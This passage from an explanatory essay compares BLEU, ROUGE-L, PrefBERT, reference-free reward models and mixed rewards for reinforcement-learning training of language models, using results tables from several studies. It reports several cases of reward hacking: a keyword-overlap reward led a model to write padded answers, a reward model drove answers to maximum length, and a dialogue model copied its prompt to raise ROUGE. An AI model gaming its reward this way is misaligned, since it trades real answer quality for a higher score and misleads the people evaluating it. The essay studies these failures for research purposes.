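But VeriScore doesn't check whether the answer addresses the question. When asked how old the world's oldest living person is, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong date of birth and never stated an age. It added that she had lived through both world wars and the Great Depression, which gave VeriScore several easily verified claims to count. VeriScore counted the claim about the Depression twice, once as supported and once as unsupported.

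### A less favourable test

Jiang and colleagues, whose own reward checks keywords and style, included BLEU in their comparisons. They trained on 10,000 randomly chosen requests with references from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives averages over five benchmarks and three training runs. These benchmarks differ from Chang and colleagues', so the numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-3B (base) | Llama-3.1-8B (assistant) |
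|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 9.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| BLEU reward | 31.6 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| Ordinary, same prompts | 36.3 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 | 44.3 |
| Keywords and style | 39.8 | 31.1 | 46.3 |

BLEU again improved the base models greatly, but it did worse than every alternative except a random reward. Part of the difference from *BLEUBERI* may come from the prompts, since Chang and colleagues found that random prompts gave results 4.6 points lower than hard ones. Jiang and colleagues also had less reason to make BLEU work well than to make their own method work well.

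The Llama result is more worrying. The developer had already fully trained this version as an assistant, and training it on BLEU lowered its average score by 1.5 points, while ordinary training on the same prompts raised it by 2.2. The largest fall was on IFEval, from 76.8 to 69.2. IFEval uses small programs to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit, so bias in a language-model judge can't explain the fall.

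In one of the keyword experiments, a strong model exploited an overlap reward. The normal reward penalises keywords that are repeated or out of order. When the researchers replaced it with the share of the reference's keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote excessively long answers to fit more of them in, and its average was 17.8 instead of 31.1. The references and keywords were the same in both versions. BLEU's brevity penalty and precision probably protect it against this trick, but that protection comes from the formula, not from the quality of the model or the references.

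Jiang and colleagues' timings also weaken the efficiency argument for BLEU. BLEU scores an answer in a tiny fraction of the time a reward model needs, but generating the answers and updating the model being trained take far longer than scoring. A full training step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with the reward model, a saving of only 7%. References also cost a little money. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude to write 50,000 of them.

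### ROUGE-L against a learned comparison

One alternative keeps the reference but replaces word matching with a model that judges similarity. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a small network for this, PrefBERT, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. It reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 rated answers. Yapei Chang is also the first author of *BLEUBERI*.

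They trained Qwen2.5 assistants with GRPO on questions from Reddit and general writing requests. One of the other rewards was BERTScore, which also compares meaning. GPT-4 rated answers to the full test set, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them.

| Reward (3-billion-parameter model) | GPT-4 rating (1–5) | Human rating (1–5) | Words per answer |
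|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model without references | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| None (ordinary training) | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training on ROUGE-L. Human raters scored it 0.10 higher than the starting model, but on 150 prompts that gap is too small to mean much. GPT-4's rating of a model half the size fell much further, from 3.21 to 2.62, and no human ratings offset that result. On the Reddit questions, the share of this smaller model's answers rated 4 or higher fell from 49% to 6%.

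Li and colleagues describe the ROUGE-L model's answers as generic and sometimes repetitive. Asked to categorise some AI technologies, it defined each one instead. Repeated word pairs made up 8.6% of its text, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. The average reward rose by only 0.05 during training, which suggests that ROUGE-L was a weak training signal.

The human ratings support PrefBERT less clearly than the paper's abstract implies. Its overall rating of 3.36 is only 0.05 above ROUGE-L's, though it had a larger lead in answers rated 4 or higher (51% to 42%). PrefBERT's ratings on the three datasets are also all at least 3.5, so they can't average 3.36, and the table contains either an error or an unexplained difference in samples.

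These results don't favour reference-free reward models either. The one in this experiment rewarded length, and within 60 steps the trained model's answers had reached the maximum of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated them highly, but people disliked the padding and rated them well below the starting model's answers. On the human ratings, ROUGE-L was a safer reward than the reward model. It was also far safer than ordinary training, which taught the model to imitate casual and often poor Reddit answers.

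The experiments suggest that rewarding word overlap helps less when the starting model is stronger, which defenders of BLEU may not expect. The clear gains came from base models, which still had to learn to answer requests at all. Llama's assistant version got worse with BLEU, and by GPT-4's ratings both Qwen assistants got worse with ROUGE-L. A better starting model writes less nonsense, so word matching has fewer obvious failures to correct.

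### Longer training and mixed rewards

Over-optimisation usually appears only after long training, and most of these runs were short. In *BLEUBERI*, going from 1,000 hard prompts to 5,000 raised the average from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model but lowered it slightly with BLEU, from 45.3 to 44.6. The 4,000 added prompts were by definition less hard, which may explain the drop.

*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* used far more data, with over 200,000 translation examples and about 107,000 questions about recordings. Training on BLEU was stable with a small KL penalty but diverged without it, especially on the larger datasets. With the penalty, training on BLEU raised the larger model's translation BLEU score from 32.5 to 35.1, while ordinary training lowered it to 31.6. This favours BLEU as a reward for tasks with a fairly fixed answer, although the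 study measured success only with overlap metrics and BERTScore.

Other researchers have tried BLEU as a minor part of a mixture. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) used a weighted sum of BLEU, a learned quality score and a format check as the reward. On one of the paper's overall measures, training with the learned score but without BLEU scored 64.48, while training with BLEU but without the learned score scored 65.49. Adding BLEU to the learned score with a weight of 0.05 gave the best result, 67.25, and a weight of 0.1 gave 66.80. BLEU therefore did better than the learned score when each was used without the other, although the paper treats the results as evidence that the learned score captures more than BLEU does. The more useful finding is that combining these two dissimilar rewards worked better than using either without the other.

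An experiment on translation between Tibetan and Chinese suggests the opposite. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports the best results for a reward that combines similarity of meaning with a check that the output is in the right language. Adding BLEU to that reward made the translations worse, but the test also measured similarity of meaning, which gave the reward without BLEU an advantage. The language check mattered much more than the choice between BLEU and similarity. When the reward used both BLEU and similarity but no check, the model mixed the two languages and the similarity score fell from 0.62 to 0.23.

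References can also provide a reward without any comparison of texts. In RLPR, the reward is the probability that the model assigns to the words of the reference answer. Jiang and colleagues found that this beat BLEU on all three of their models, by 3.7 to 5.1 points. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several variants, including one that ranks a group of attempts by how well each helps the model predict the reference. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tests rewards of this kind against ROUGE-L, which it treats as the standard overlap reward for long answers.

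### From requests to conversation

Overlap rewards remain in use for tasks where a reference is only one of countless good answers. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) trains models to write poetry and to process meeting transcripts with the reward

$$r=0.6\,F_1+0.4\,\text{ROUGE-L}$$

This is very close to the composite that a dialogue researcher might choose. In the cinema invitation example, it gives 0 to the sensible acceptance, 0.824 to the muddled near-copy and 0.644 to the reference in reverse order. A strong model is unlikely to write a poem backwards, but it could learn to favour the most common words in poems on a given theme, for the same reason that frequent words scored well in ConvAI2.

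The sensible acceptance would score zero even if a stronger model wrote it. A better reference wouldn't help either, unless it also accepted the invitation. A strong model could write ten references that cover acceptance, refusal and a question about the film, and BLEU would then reward a reply that matched any of them. It would also reward a bland reply that matched the most popular of the ten, as "I don't know what you mean" did on Reddit.

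Copying is also still a risk. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) trains a small model with GRPO to play someone with a substance use disorder talking to a counsellor. The reward encourages the model to use the counsellor's question and a description of the patient's thinking, both of which are in the prompt, and to keep its replies to a suitable length. When the researchers trained with only part of this reward, the replies had very high ROUGE scores against the prompt because the model was repeating it word for word instead of talking like a patient.
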